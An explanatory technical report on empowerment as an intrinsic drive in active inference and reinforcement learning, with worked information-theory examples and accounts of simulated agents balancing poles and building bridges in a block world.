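# Empowerment in active inference: agents that seek control over their own future states

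## What are information channels, and what is active inference?

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence its later observations. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, credit the idea to Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who introduced it in 2005 as a drive for agents with no set task. Active inference is a theory of perception and action in which an agent uses a probabilistic model of its surroundings to infer their state, and favours the courses of action that score best under that model. It developed separately, from the free energy principle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston.

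They do share a picture of what an agent is.

### The perception-action loop

In both traditions, the agent cannot directly observe the state of the world. At each step, this hidden state produces an observation, and the agent picks an action. The action and the current state together determine the next state, perhaps only probabilistically.

```
hidden state sₜ → observation oₜ → action aₜ → next state sₜ₊₁ → observation oₜ₊₁ → ...
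        └───────────────────────────────────────────↑
```

In *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) give the example of a heat source, where the sensation of warmth is the observation and the temperature of the source is the hidden state. The agent may choose its action using only the latest observation, or it may also remember and use earlier ones. Engineers call this kind of loop a partially observable Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

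Salge and colleagues write S for the sensor reading and R for the state of the world, whereas active inference papers write o for the observation and s for the hidden state. The rest of this report uses the active inference notation.

### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is before anyone has looked at it:

```
H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)
```

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right. A two-headed coin has 0 bits.

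Mutual information is the drop in that uncertainty about one variable when another becomes known:

```
I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)
```

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and lays a second coin next to it with the same side up. Someone who has seen neither coin has 1 bit of uncertainty about the copy. Seeing the original removes all of it, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the copyist makes a mistake one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information falls to 0.53 bits. Two coins tossed separately have 0 bits of mutual information. Mutual information is symmetric, meaning each variable is equally informative about the other, so it is not enough on its own to determine which variable influenced which.

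A channel is a fixed rule that gives the probability of each output for each input. How much information passes through it depends on how the sender uses it. Take a lamp that is off and a button that lights it. Someone who presses half the time, at random, produces 1 bit of mutual information between button and lamp. Someone who always presses produces 0 bits, since the lamp then always lights and there is no variation for the button to account for. The wiring is the same in both cases. Channel capacity measures the wiring and leaves the sender's habits out of it, by taking the best case over all the ways in which the sender could choose inputs:

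```
C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)
```

The capacity is 1 bit for the lamp, whether or not anyone presses the button. If the wire is broken, it is 0. If the onlooker relies on a light sensor that is wrong one time in ten, it is 0.53 bits. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later observations.

### The agent's model

*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) reverses the biologist's question of what things must do in order to exist. It starts from things that exist and works out what they must do. In outline, anything that persists and has a statistical boundary between itself and its surroundings will behave as if it were gathering evidence for a model of those surroundings. Friston and colleagues accept that the principle, as a piece of mathematics, is not falsifiable. They compare it to the principle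 of least action in physics, which is no guide to throwing a ball. Researchers have a falsifiable theory only once they commit to a specific model for a specific creature or machine. The calculations that follow need only the recipe for building agents, so they hold whether or not the principle describes living things well.

The recipe begins with the generative model, which has four parts in the standard version with discrete states. The lamp example illustrates them with made-up numbers.

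| Part | What it specifies | For the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| A | How states produce observations | The sensor reads "bright" 90% of the time when the lamp is on, 10% when it is off |
| B | How actions change states | Pressing puts the lamp on; waiting leaves it as it was |
| C | Which observations the agent prefers | "Bright" 80%, "dark" 20% |
| D | Where the agent starts | On or off, equally likely |

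*Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026) describes how the parts work together when the agent plans. D starts the process, B predicts the states that candidate actions would lead to, A turns those states into predicted observations, and C scores the observations.

C is the unusual entry because it expresses a preference as a probability. Active inference has no separate reward signal. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues describe this approach as an optimism bias. The model assigns a higher probability to preferred sensations, which makes courses of action that would produce them more plausible. In this literature, a "belief" is only a probability distribution, and the term doesn't imply that the agent holds it consciously.

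The agent's model is also distinct from the process that governs the environment, which *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) calls the generative process. The agent in that paper learns its A and B from experience. If its B is wrong, it will plan for effects that its actions do not have.

### Scoring present beliefs

When an observation comes in, the agent has to revise its beliefs about the hidden state. Bayes' rule gives the right answer, but it requires the model evidence, P(o), the probability that the model assigns to the observations actually received. To get that number the agent must sum over every hidden history that could have produced them, which is hopeless for a model of any size. So the agent works with an approximate belief Q(s) and adjusts it to lower the variational free energy:

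```
F = D[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − E[log P(o|s)]
      complexity        accuracy
```

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. E means an average, here over Q. The first term increases F as the agent's beliefs move away from where they were, and the second reduces F as those beliefs make the observation more likely. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues show that F can never fall below −log P(o), called surprise, and that it exceeds surprise by exactly the divergence between Q and the exact Bayesian posterior.

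In the lamp example, the agent starts at 50/50 and the sensor reads "bright". That reading had a probability of one half under the model, so the surprise is 1 bit. (Active inference papers mostly use natural logarithms, but bits make the figures comparable with capacity.) If the agent ignores the reading and stays at 50/50, its complexity is zero but its accuracy is poor, and its free energy is 1.74 bits. If it becomes certain that the lamp is on, its free energy is 1.15 bits. Free energy is lowest when the agent is 90% confident that the lamp is on, as Bayes' rule prescribes, and it then equals the surprise of 1 bit.

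### Scoring policies

Variational free energy applies to observations that have already arrived. To choose what to do, the agent needs a score for policies, meaning sequences of future actions, and for those the observations have yet to come. Expected free energy, written G, fills the gap by averaging over the observations that the model predicts under each policy π. Lower is better. It has two standard forms. The first is risk plus ambiguity:

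```
G(π) = D[Q(o|π) ‖ P(o)] + E[H[P(o|s)]]
             risk             ambiguity
```

Here P(o) stands for the preferences in C. Risk is the divergence between the outcomes predicted under the policy and the outcomes the agent prefers. *Normative active inference* (2025) defines ambiguity as the conditional entropy of observations given the hidden state, which is how uncertain the agent would still be about what it will observe if it knew the hidden state exactly. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect of the ambiguity term with a person who has lost their keys at night and looks first under the streetlight, where they can see whether the keys are there.

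The second form is the negative expected log preference minus the information gain:

```
G(π) = −E[log P(o)] − E[D[Q(s|o,π) ‖ Q(s|π)]]
        preference        information gain
```

The preference term is small when the policy leads to observations the agent prefers. Information gain is how much the agent expects the resulting observation to change its beliefs about the hidden state, and it equals the mutual information between hidden state and observation under that policy.

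Suppose the lamp agent, before it has taken any reading, compares pressing the button with waiting and then reading the sensor. In bits:

| Policy | Risk | Ambiguity | Negative expected log preference | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Wait | 0.32 | 0.47 | 1.32 | 0.53 | 0.79 |

Both forms give the same totals, and pressing scores better. The agent learns nothing by pressing, since it already knows the lamp will be on, but pressing makes "bright" likely. With indifferent preferences (bright and dark at 50% each), waiting scores better, at 0.47 against 1.00 for pressing, because the agent can learn something only by waiting. A single score thus covers both seeking preferred outcomes and seeking information, which active inference researchers count among its main attractions.

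#### How the two forms are linked

The totals in the table agree exactly because the preferences are about observations. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, prove that equality from Bayes' rule. Many papers begin elsewhere, though, with the definition

```
G(π) = E[log Q(s|π) − log P(o,s)]
```

in which P(o,s) is a joint model of states and observations with the preferences built in. There are two ways to split P(o,s). Splitting it into P(o|s) and P(s) yields ambiguity plus a risk measured over hidden states instead of observations, with no approximation so long as the agent predicts with the same A. Splitting it into P(s|o) and P(o) leads towards the information-gain form, but only with a substitution, which Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, writes out: in place of P(s|o), the agent uses Q(s|o,π), the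 belief it would itself hold after following the policy and seeing the result. That is the approximation that links the two forms.

Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues give the error as the average divergence between those two beliefs. A divergence cannot be negative, so the version with risk over states is always at least as large as the information-gain version. For the lamp, an 80% preference for "bright" corresponds to an 87.5% preference for "on". With risk over states, pressing then scores 0.66 bits and waiting 1.07, so the errors are 0.14 and 0.27. Pressing still scores lower than waiting, but the error varies from policy to policy, so the two versions can rank policies differently. The remark by Champion and colleagues that minimising the larger quantity will also minimise the smaller one is therefore too strong.

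Champion and colleagues make a stronger case when they warn that an agent using the same A for its predictions and its preferences cannot prefer every possible distribution of observations. In their example, observations match the state only 60% of the time, and the agent is supposed to prefer one observation at 80%. Solving for the matching preferences over states gives 2 and −1, which are not probabilities, so no distribution over states in the agent's model could produce the preferred observations. They explain that the designer has defined two incompatible distributions over the same observation, one set directly as the preferences and the other implied by A and the preferences over states. They also object that authors use the symbol P(o) both for what the agent prefers to observe and for what its model predicts it will observe. Kiefer, by contrast, does not consider a separate preference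 distribution fundamental to active inference, and points to formulations in which one generative model represents both predictions and preferences.

#### From scores to actions

In the last step, as Torresan and colleagues describe it, the agent gives each policy a probability that falls exponentially with the sum of its expected free energy and its variational free energy, which measures how poorly the policy fits the observations so far. The agent then takes the action with the highest total probability, summed over all the policies that recommend it. In the lamp example, where there are no past observations to fit, pressing gets about 55% and waiting 45%, so the agent presses.

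When the agent is still learning A and B, Torresan and colleagues subtract two further terms from the score, which represent the information the agent expects to gain about the model's parameters, as distinct from the current state. The agent's preferences affect how much it learns about these parameters. In a simulated grid world, they compared agents that preferred only the final goal with agents that also had intermediate goals. The agents with intermediate goals performed best but learned less about how their actions moved them around.

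All of this depends on the horizon, the number of steps ahead that the agent considers. Champion and colleagues point out that the number of policies grows exponentially with the horizon. With five possible actions and ten steps, an agent would have almost ten million sequences to score, so practical agents search only part of the tree.

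## What does empowerment measure, and how is it calculated?

The original definition of empowerment, from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, gives the channel capacity for a particular starting state and horizon:

```
Empₙ(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; O | s)
```

Here s is the agent's starting state and n is the horizon. A is a sequence of n actions, treated as a single choice, and a is a particular sequence. O is the observation that arrives after the last action. The environment fixes the channel p(o|a,s), which is the probability of each observation when the agent carries out sequence a from state s. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions p(a) on action sequences.

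Empowerment concerns potential influence, as Salge and colleagues stress, so the distribution p(a) does not describe how the agent behaves. An agent that never moves has the same empowerment as one that moves constantly, if both are in the same state.

Maximising over action distributions matters because many actions may have the same effect. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2010) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If every action is equally likely, the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits, which suggests that the agent has almost no choice. The maximising distribution gives the last action a probability of one half, which raises the mutual information to 1 bit, the correct value for two distinct outcomes.

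The channel must also be causal, giving the probability of an observation when the agent itself sets the action, because a correlation between the two could have another source. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, builds a small world in which an outside schedule drives the changes. The correct model gives 0 bits of empowerment, but a model that treats the schedule as the agent's choice gives 1 bit.

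### Two readings of the same number

Since mutual information is symmetric, there are two ways to write it out:

```
I(A;O|s) = H(O|s) − H(O|A,s)     varied outcomes, little of it chance
         = H(A|s) − H(A|O,s)     varied actions, recoverable from their effects
```

On the first reading, an agent has high empowerment when it could bring about many different observations and its actions determine which one occurs. A television showing static produces many different observations, but if the remote control does nothing, H(O|A,s) equals H(O|s) and the difference is zero. A screen that is always blank also gives zero, because there is no variety in the observations.

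The second reading measures how well someone who saw only the final observation could work out what the agent had done. If ten buttons have the same effect, the agent's choice of button can have up to 3.32 bits of entropy, but an observer could recover none of that information from the outcome. Both readings always give the same total, but the first is more convenient for counting outcomes, and the neural network methods are based on the second.

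### Counting outcomes in a corridor

In a deterministic world, each action sequence has exactly one result, so H(O|A,s) is zero and empowerment depends only on the entropy of the observations. This entropy is largest when all reachable observations are equally likely, so empowerment equals log₂ of the number of different observations the agent can reach, as Salge and colleagues show.

An agent in a corridor of five cells can go left, stay or go right, and can see which cell it is in. Walking into a wall leaves it where it was. From the middle, it can reach three cells in one step, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. At an end, it can only stay or move inwards, so its empowerment is 1 bit. In two steps, it can reach all five cells from the middle (log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits), but only three from an end (1.585 bits).

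| Horizon | End cell | Next to the end | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 2 steps | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.32 |
| 3 steps | 2.00 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 4 steps | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |

There are nine two-step sequences from the middle but only five destinations, since "left, right" and "stay, stay" both end where they began. Choosing among the nine at random makes the middle cell the most likely destination and gives 2.20 bits. The maximising distribution instead makes all five destinations equally likely.

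Klyubin and colleagues first applied the measure to a ten-by-ten grid maze. Salge and colleagues report that five-step empowerment there ranged from 3.46 bits in the most cramped position, where the agent could reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits in the most open one, where it could reach 46.

### A noisy lever

Counting no longer works once actions have uncertain results. Suppose a panel has two buttons, one to raise a lever and one to lower it, and the lever does the opposite of what the agent pressed with probability ε. Whichever button the agent presses, it remains uncertain about the result by H(ε), the entropy of a coin with bias ε. The most varied outcome is an even split between up and down, worth 1 bit, and pressing the buttons equally often achieves it. So the capacity is

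```
Emp = 1 − H(ε)
```

At ε = 0.2, empowerment is 0.278 bits. The agent has lost nearly three-quarters of its empowerment, even though the lever works correctly four times in five. At ε = 0.5, the buttons make no difference and empowerment is 0. Above 0.5 it rises again, reaching a full bit when the lever always does the opposite, because a perfectly reversed control is as informative as a perfect one.

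#### The Blahut–Arimoto iteration

The lever is symmetrical, which is why an even split is best. For most noisy channels nobody can read off the best p(a), and the standard method for discrete actions is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which improves a guess in rounds:

1. Start with every sequence equally likely. None may start at zero, because the later steps only multiply and could never bring it back.
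2. Work out how likely each observation is overall, p(o|s), under the current p(a).
3. Score each sequence by how far its own outcomes depart from that overall pattern: d(a) = Σ p(o|a,s) log₂[p(o|a,s) / p(o|s)], summed over observations.
4. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.
5. Estimate empowerment as the average of d(a) under p(a), and repeat from step 2 until the estimate stops changing.

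Sequences gain weight if their outcomes are distinctive and lose weight if other sequences lead to the same outcomes. For example, a sticky lever starts in the lower position. The "down" button leaves it there, and the "up" button raises it only half the time.

| Round | p(up) | Score of "down" | Score of "up" | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| After 1 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
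| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

The method shifts weight away from the unreliable button until both scores agree. The true capacity always lies between the estimate and the highest score, so the error is at most the gap between them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) runs the iteration until a gap of this kind falls to a hundred-millionth of a nat (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

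The algorithm has to score every sequence in every round, so its computation grows exponentially with the horizon, as it does when an active inference agent scores its policies.

### Continuous movement

Positions and speeds vary continuously. If a robot could set its motor to any real number and read the result without error, it could distinguish infinitely many actions, and its empowerment would be infinite in almost every state. Empowerment is finite only when noise or limited resolution restricts how many actions the robot can distinguish.

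The crudest fix is to round the readings into bins. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves 0.2 units at a time along a line, with positions rounded to the nearest whole number. The agent appears more empowered at 1.5 than at 1.0 because a single step from 1.5 can change the rounded value and a step from 1.0 cannot, even though the line is the same everywhere. This difference is an artefact of the rounding unless the agent's own sensor rounds positions in the same way.

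To avoid bins, Jung and colleagues assume Gaussian noise, draw random samples of each action sequence's outcomes, and use them to estimate the scores in the Blahut–Arimoto iteration. This can handle complicated dynamics, but the computation per round grows with the number of samples times the square of the number of sequences.

#### The linear-Gaussian approximation

A much faster method replaces the true dynamics with a linear approximation. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*. They first predict what would happen if the agent did nothing, then calculate how a small push at each moment would shift the final state. They assume the agent draws its pushes from a Gaussian distribution and add Gaussian noise to the observation. Finally, they cap the total power P of the pushes, because otherwise the agent could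 overcome any noise by pushing harder.

A standard piece of linear algebra, the singular value decomposition, splits the resulting channel into independent directions. In direction i, a push of size 1 moves the observation by σᵢ. With noise of variance N in each direction, the capacity is

```
C = max over Pᵢ of Σ ½ log₂(1 + σᵢ² Pᵢ / N),   where Σ Pᵢ ≤ P
```

(Salge and colleagues print σᵢ without the square, but power goes with the square of the push, so the square belongs there.)

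The optimal way to divide the power among the directions is called water-filling. The strongest direction gets all the power at first. Each extra unit there brings a smaller gain than the last, and once that gain falls to what the first unit would bring in the second direction, the two share any further power. The optimal amounts are Pᵢ = max(0, w − N/σᵢ²), with the "water level" w set so that they add up to P.

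The ranking of states therefore depends on the agent's power limit, P. Suppose the agent can move the observation in only one direction in state X, with σ = 2.5, and in two directions in state Y, with σ = 2 and σ = 1. The noise variance is 1. At P = 0.5, all of the power in Y goes into the better direction, and X has the higher empowerment, with 1.02 bits compared with 0.79 for Y. At P = 10, the power in Y splits into about 5.4 and 4.6, and Y has the higher empowerment, with 3.49 bits compared with 2.99 for X. Salge and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulated pendulum. When they raised the power limit, a new ridge of high empowerment appeared around the position where the pendulum hangs straight down.

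The approximation is accurate only near the path the agent would follow if it did nothing. It blurs sudden gains in empowerment, such as when a box first comes within reach. In *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026) object that the actions used to measure empowerment are unrelated to the ones the agent then takes. They centre the measurement on the actions the agent is planning, so it follows the path the agent would take.

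In *C-STEP*, Daubt and Redder (2026) keep the noiseless dynamics but change the quantity they calculate. If the noise is small and the same everywhere, maximising capacity amounts to spreading the final states as evenly as possible over the region the agent can reach. They therefore define empowerment as the logarithm of that region's volume, excluding paths that end in a collision. This extends the corridor count to continuous space, but the value depends on the unit of length, so only differences in empowerment between states are meaningful.

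### Learning a lower bound

None of this helps much when the observations are camera images and the agent has no tidy formula for p(o|a,s). Mohamed and Rezende proposed an alternative in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015), starting from the second reading, in which actions are recoverable from their effects. Working out the exact probability of each sequence after seeing the outcome, p(a|o,s), is too hard. A neural network can learn an approximate guess, q(a|o,s), and the guess gives a lower bound:

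```
I(A;O|s)  ≥  H(A|s) + E[log₂ q(a|o,s)]

gap  =  E[ D( p(a|o,s) ‖ q(a|o,s) ) ]
```

*INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL* (2022) gives the derivation line by line. Substituting q into the exact formula leaves a remainder, which is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same kind of gap that separates variational free energy from surprise. The remainder is zero only when q is exact.

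For the lever with ε = 0.2, someone who sees it go up should be 80% sure that the agent pressed "up". A guesser who is only 60% sure gives a bound of 0.146 bits, about half the true value of 0.278. An overconfident guesser who is 99% sure gives a worse bound of −0.34 bits, even though the true value can never be negative.

A second shortfall arises because the agent also has to search for the best p(a), and any worse distribution gives less than the capacity, even with a perfect guesser. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how Mohamed and Rezende alternate between training the guesser and searching for p(a), with a limit on the entropy of the actions to keep the process from diverging. Its statement that maximising the bound is equivalent to maximising mutual information holds only if the guesser becomes exact.

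An agent choosing where to go only needs to rank states correctly, so a gap between the bound and the exact value does no harm if it is the same size in every state. Mohamed and Rezende compared heatmaps of the bound, calculated from images of 20 by 20 pixels, with exact Blahut–Arimoto values in fixed environments of at most 400 states, and the peaks were in the same places. This is decent evidence that the bound preserves the ranking in small, static environments, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee that the gap will be the same across states in larger ones.

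### Acting on feedback

All the calculations so far use open-loop sequences, in which the agent commits to every action in advance and observes the result only at the end. Real agents watch what happens and adjust. Salge and colleagues suspected that allowing for such adjustments would make little difference in most scenarios.

When outcomes are partly random, empowerment can depend on whether the agent fixes its actions in advance or responds to what it observes. For example, suppose a lamp has two buttons, "on" and "off", whose wiring is straight or crossed at random on each trial, and an indicator shows the wiring just before the agent presses a button. If the agent fixes its choice in advance, the lamp ends up on half the time whichever button it chose, so its open-loop empowerment is 0 bits. An agent that reads the indicator first can put the lamp in either state, which gives it 1 bit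 of empowerment.

*Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) compares open-loop and closed-loop empowerment in a grid world where moving blindly through the open area can send the agent back to its starting point. Longer fixed action sequences make a reset more likely, so the open-loop value at the centre soon falls as the horizon grows, and the highest value is in a corridor off to one side. With policies that respond to the current state, the centre has the highest value. An agent relying on the open-loop value would therefore head for the wrong place. The paper reports that closed-loop empowerment grows with the square of the horizon, but that rate fits the number of reachable cells rather than its logarithm, which grows far more slowly.

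Feedback also spoils ordinary mutual information as a measure of influence. Suppose the agent at the lamp always reads the indicator and turns the lamp on. Its button presses now match the indicator perfectly, so the record of actions shares 1 bit with the record of observations. But that bit runs from the world to the agent, and the lamp never varies at all. Capdepuy's solution, as *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) recounts, was to use directed information, which counts only what flows from actions to later observations:

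```
I(A → O) = Σₜ I(A₁,…,Aₜ ; Oₜ | O₁,…,Oₜ₋₁)
```

The term for each step measures how much knowing the actions so far reduces uncertainty about the newest observation, given the earlier observations. For the agent that always turns the lamp on, every term is zero. If it instead tosses a coin to decide between light and dark, the last term is 1 bit.

Closed-loop empowerment is the maximum directed information over all policies in which each action may depend on everything that has happened so far. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that it is never smaller than the open-loop value. The policies include fixed action sequences, for which directed information equals mutual information. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) treats directed information as the proper starting point for this reason, and allows the actions and observations to come from any two time intervals. Directed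 information is also convenient to calculate. *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017) derives a recursion in which the value of a state is the information from the next step plus the expected value of the following state, much as planning algorithms calculate future reward.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also count the whole path instead of just the final observation, which can change the value even when the agent gains no new ability. In the corridor, the nine two-step sequences from the middle lead to five destinations but follow nine different paths, so counting paths raises the value from 2.32 to 3.17 bits.

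### What the number depends on

Someone has to choose the horizon before calculating empowerment. In the corridor, the middle cell has the same value as its neighbours at one step but a different value at two, and at four steps every cell has the same value. Salge and colleagues call this last case the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings so powerful that no position is better than another. A longer horizon can also lower the value. Jung and colleagues work through a world of three states, one of which the agent can never leave. From one of the other states, the agent has the equivalent of 1.71 distinct outcomes at one step, 2.17 at two and 2.02 at five, because more of the action sequences end in the state it can't leave. Daubt and Redder suggest setting the horizon to the time a vehicle needs to stop from full speed, a rule of thumb for avoiding collisions that wouldn't carry over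 to other kinds of agents.

The choice of observations matters just as much. If the corridor agent's sensor reports only whether it is at an end, one step from the middle always leads to "not at an end". The middle cell, previously the most empowered, then has 0 bits, while the end cells still have 1. If the sensor instead recorded every action, all nine two-step sequences would be distinguishable from any cell, and empowerment would again be the same everywhere.

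Klyubin and colleagues tested this with a box in an open grid. When the agent could push the box but not see it, every position had the same empowerment. When it could also see the box, positions nearby had higher empowerment because the agent could now distinguish outcomes that were already possible. A box too heavy to push lowered empowerment nearby by blocking the agent's movement, whether or not the agent could see it. An agent with an incorrect model of these effects will miscalculate its empowerment.

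Empowerment does not depend on whether any of the outcomes are worth having. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case in which an assistant controls what a person can do over three steps. In one arrangement, the person can flip any of seven switches that affect nothing they care about, or leave them alone, which gives eight options per step and 9 bits in total. In the other, the switches are frozen but the person can reach any of four possible goals, which gives 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore choose the arrangement with the useless switches.

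They designed that example to make the point, so they also compared the scores in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each. Every outcome was a possible goal, and none of the options was designed to be worthless. Across the states of an environment, the rank correlation between empowerment and a score that rises with the person's ability to attain their goals averaged 0.58.

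## What does an agent do when empowerment is its only drive?

Empowerment belongs to a state, so calculating it does not yet tell an agent what to do. As Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, points out, an agent can't literally maximise the empowerment of the state it is in, because the definition already takes the maximum. What it can do is move to states where the value is higher. For that it needs a rule, and the usual one is greedy:

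1. Observe the current state.
2. Predict the state that each available action would lead to.
3. Calculate the n-step empowerment of each predicted state.
4. Take the action that leads to the highest value, choosing at random if there is a tie.
5. Go back to step 1.

The agent uses the sequences in step 3 only to measure its potential influence, and the action it then takes need not belong to any of them.

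In the five-cell corridor, an agent that starts at an end with a two-step horizon walks to the middle and stays there. With a one-step horizon, it steps away from the end and then wanders among the three inner cells, which have equal empowerment. With a four-step horizon, all five cells have equal empowerment, so it wanders along the whole corridor.

### Poles, bicycles and gymnasts

Jung and colleagues ran this loop on three simulated machines that control engineers commonly use as tests. At first they gave the agent the true dynamics, with some added noise.

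The simplest machine was a pole, one metre long and weighing one kilogram, with a motor at its hinge. The pole started out hanging down, and the motor had only about half the strength needed to lift it directly, so the agent had to swing it back and forth to build up energy. The agent could choose between five levels of torque and looked three steps ahead, which gave it 125 sequences to compare. It swung the pole up and kept it balanced for the rest of the 20-second run. Its behaviour was nearly the same as the best possible behaviour Jung and colleagues then calculated for an agent with the explicit goal of getting the pole upright as fast as possible.

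The upright position has high empowerment because it is unstable. Gravity amplifies any small push near the top, so different torques soon lead to very different positions, whereas near the bottom gravity pulls the pole back and keeps those positions close together.

The second machine was a bicycle moving at 10 km/h. It counted as fallen once it leaned more than 12 degrees. The agent kept it upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting leans and roll speeds, and in many of the failures no rider could have saved it. One failure came from the random sampling in the empowerment estimate, and it disappeared when the researchers used more samples.

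The third was the acrobot, a two-part figure that hangs from a bar like a gymnast and can apply force only at the hips. With a five-step horizon, it swung itself up into a handstand and held it, but the designers had already solved the balancing for it. Its two basic actions, full force in either direction, were enough for the swing but not for the balance, so Jung and colleagues added a third, "balance", which applies a controller designed for the handstand position. This makes the result less impressive, though the agent still had to find its way up because the controller is useless elsewhere.

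#### When the agent has to learn the dynamics

In a second experiment with the pole, the agent started without knowing what its actions would do. It fitted a statistical model to its experience, updated it every ten steps, and calculated empowerment from the model's predictions. Jung and colleagues also added a bonus for uncertainty. The less certain the prediction of an action's result, the closer they moved that action's score to the highest possible value, log₂ 125, or about 7 bits. This gave the agent a second drive, towards the unfamiliar, which faded as the model improved.

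They compared it with RMAX, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that tries out everything it has not yet visited and then optimises an explicit objective, which here penalised every step on which the pole was not upright and nearly still. RMAX divides the space of positions and speeds into a grid, and they tried four grid sizes.

| Agent | Episodes until performance settled |
|---|---|
| Empowerment with learned model | 3 |
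| RMAX, grid size 25 | 23 |
| RMAX, grid size 50 | 60 |
| RMAX, grid size 75 | 117 |
| RMAX, grid size 100 | 165 |

RMAX did better in the end, with final scores of about 56 and 78 in its favour. This is unsurprising because the researchers scored both agents on the cost that only RMAX was optimising.

The difference in speed is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of empowerment. The empowerment agent's model generalised from each observation to nearby states, while RMAX had to visit the grid cells one by one. RMAX also had to discover where the cost was low. Jung and colleagues used a grid for RMAX because the cost is the same almost everywhere, so a model that generalised would soon predict the same cost everywhere and miss the goal. Still, a fairer test of empowerment would give both agents the same model of the dynamics.

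### Building bridges

The agents described so far could change only their own position and speed. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) put an agent in a block world modelled on Minecraft, where it could also change its surroundings. It had twelve actions: move in one of four directions, pick up or place a block on any of six sides, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing.

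A 15-step horizon allows about 15 quadrillion possible action sequences, so the agent tried 1,000 random ones in an exact simulation of the world and counted the different places where it ended up. It used the logarithm of that count as its estimate of empowerment. It then took one greedy step and started again.

The first experiment put agents with three different bodies in identical small worlds for 1,000 turns each. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug into the ground and used the blocks to build staircases. A flying agent, for which blocks were only obstacles, cleared them out of the middle of the world. An agent that could not climb usually stayed where it was, because it could not have got out of any hole it dug. Salge and colleagues could tell from the blocks alone how the agent could move.

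In the second experiment, a stream of lava separated the climbing agent from the larger part of the world. Any agent next to lava dies. The agent usually picked up a block that lay one cell back from the stream, placed it over the lava and crossed. Nobody had told it to reach the other side, and it chose only the best next step each time. This works because the 15-step count already includes places beyond a bridge that the agent hasn't yet built. Once it has picked up a block, it needs fewer of its 15 steps for building and has more left for walking, so it can reach more places. Placing the block raises the estimate again, so the greedy rule leads the agent to finish the bridge.

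### Why death scores zero

Salge and colleagues did not penalise the agent for dying, but death reduced its empowerment to zero. Its move commands no longer had any effect, so every sequence of them ended in the same place. Empowerment here is the logarithm of the number of places the agent can reach, and the logarithm of one is zero. A fallen bicycle has zero empowerment for the same reason.

They also tested the agents with lava that spread from one corner every five turns. The agents first moved to the middle and acted with no obvious aim, then responded once the lava began to cut off their sampled paths. Most built a small island and stood on it. Others dug down, sealed the hole and excavated tunnels, and some stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. No agent died in about 50 trials, but that is compatible with a true death rate of up to about 6%, and these agents could simulate their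 world perfectly.

Death reduces an agent's empowerment to zero, the lowest possible value, but this is a finite penalty. Suppose an agent has 4 bits of empowerment and could jump to a place where it would have 5, with a 10% chance of dying on the way. If it averages over the possible results, the jump is worth 4.5 bits, so it jumps, and it will do so whenever it faces the same choice. The agent also has no reason to prefer being alive but completely immobilised to being dead, because both score zero.

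Traps have low empowerment even when they are not fatal. In a dead end, many action sequences run into the same wall, and in a pit they all end at the bottom. The agent begins to move away as soon as the danger is within its horizon, even if it doesn't recognise it as a danger. But the same calculation can also make it avoid harmless commitments.

### Keeping options open

Suppose an agent stands at a junction between two rooms whose doors lock behind anyone who enters. Within its horizon, it can reach eight places in either room or stay where it is, so it has 17 possible outcomes and an empowerment of 4.09 bits. Inside either room, it would have only eight outcomes, or 3 bits. The agent's empowerment is high at the junction because it can enter the rooms, but entering one would lower it, so a greedy agent stays at the junction permanently.

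The agent that could not climb was in this position. It never dug, even though the places it could have reached by digging counted toward its empowerment. Salge and colleagues mention a variant called sustainable empowerment, which counts only the states from which the agent could return.

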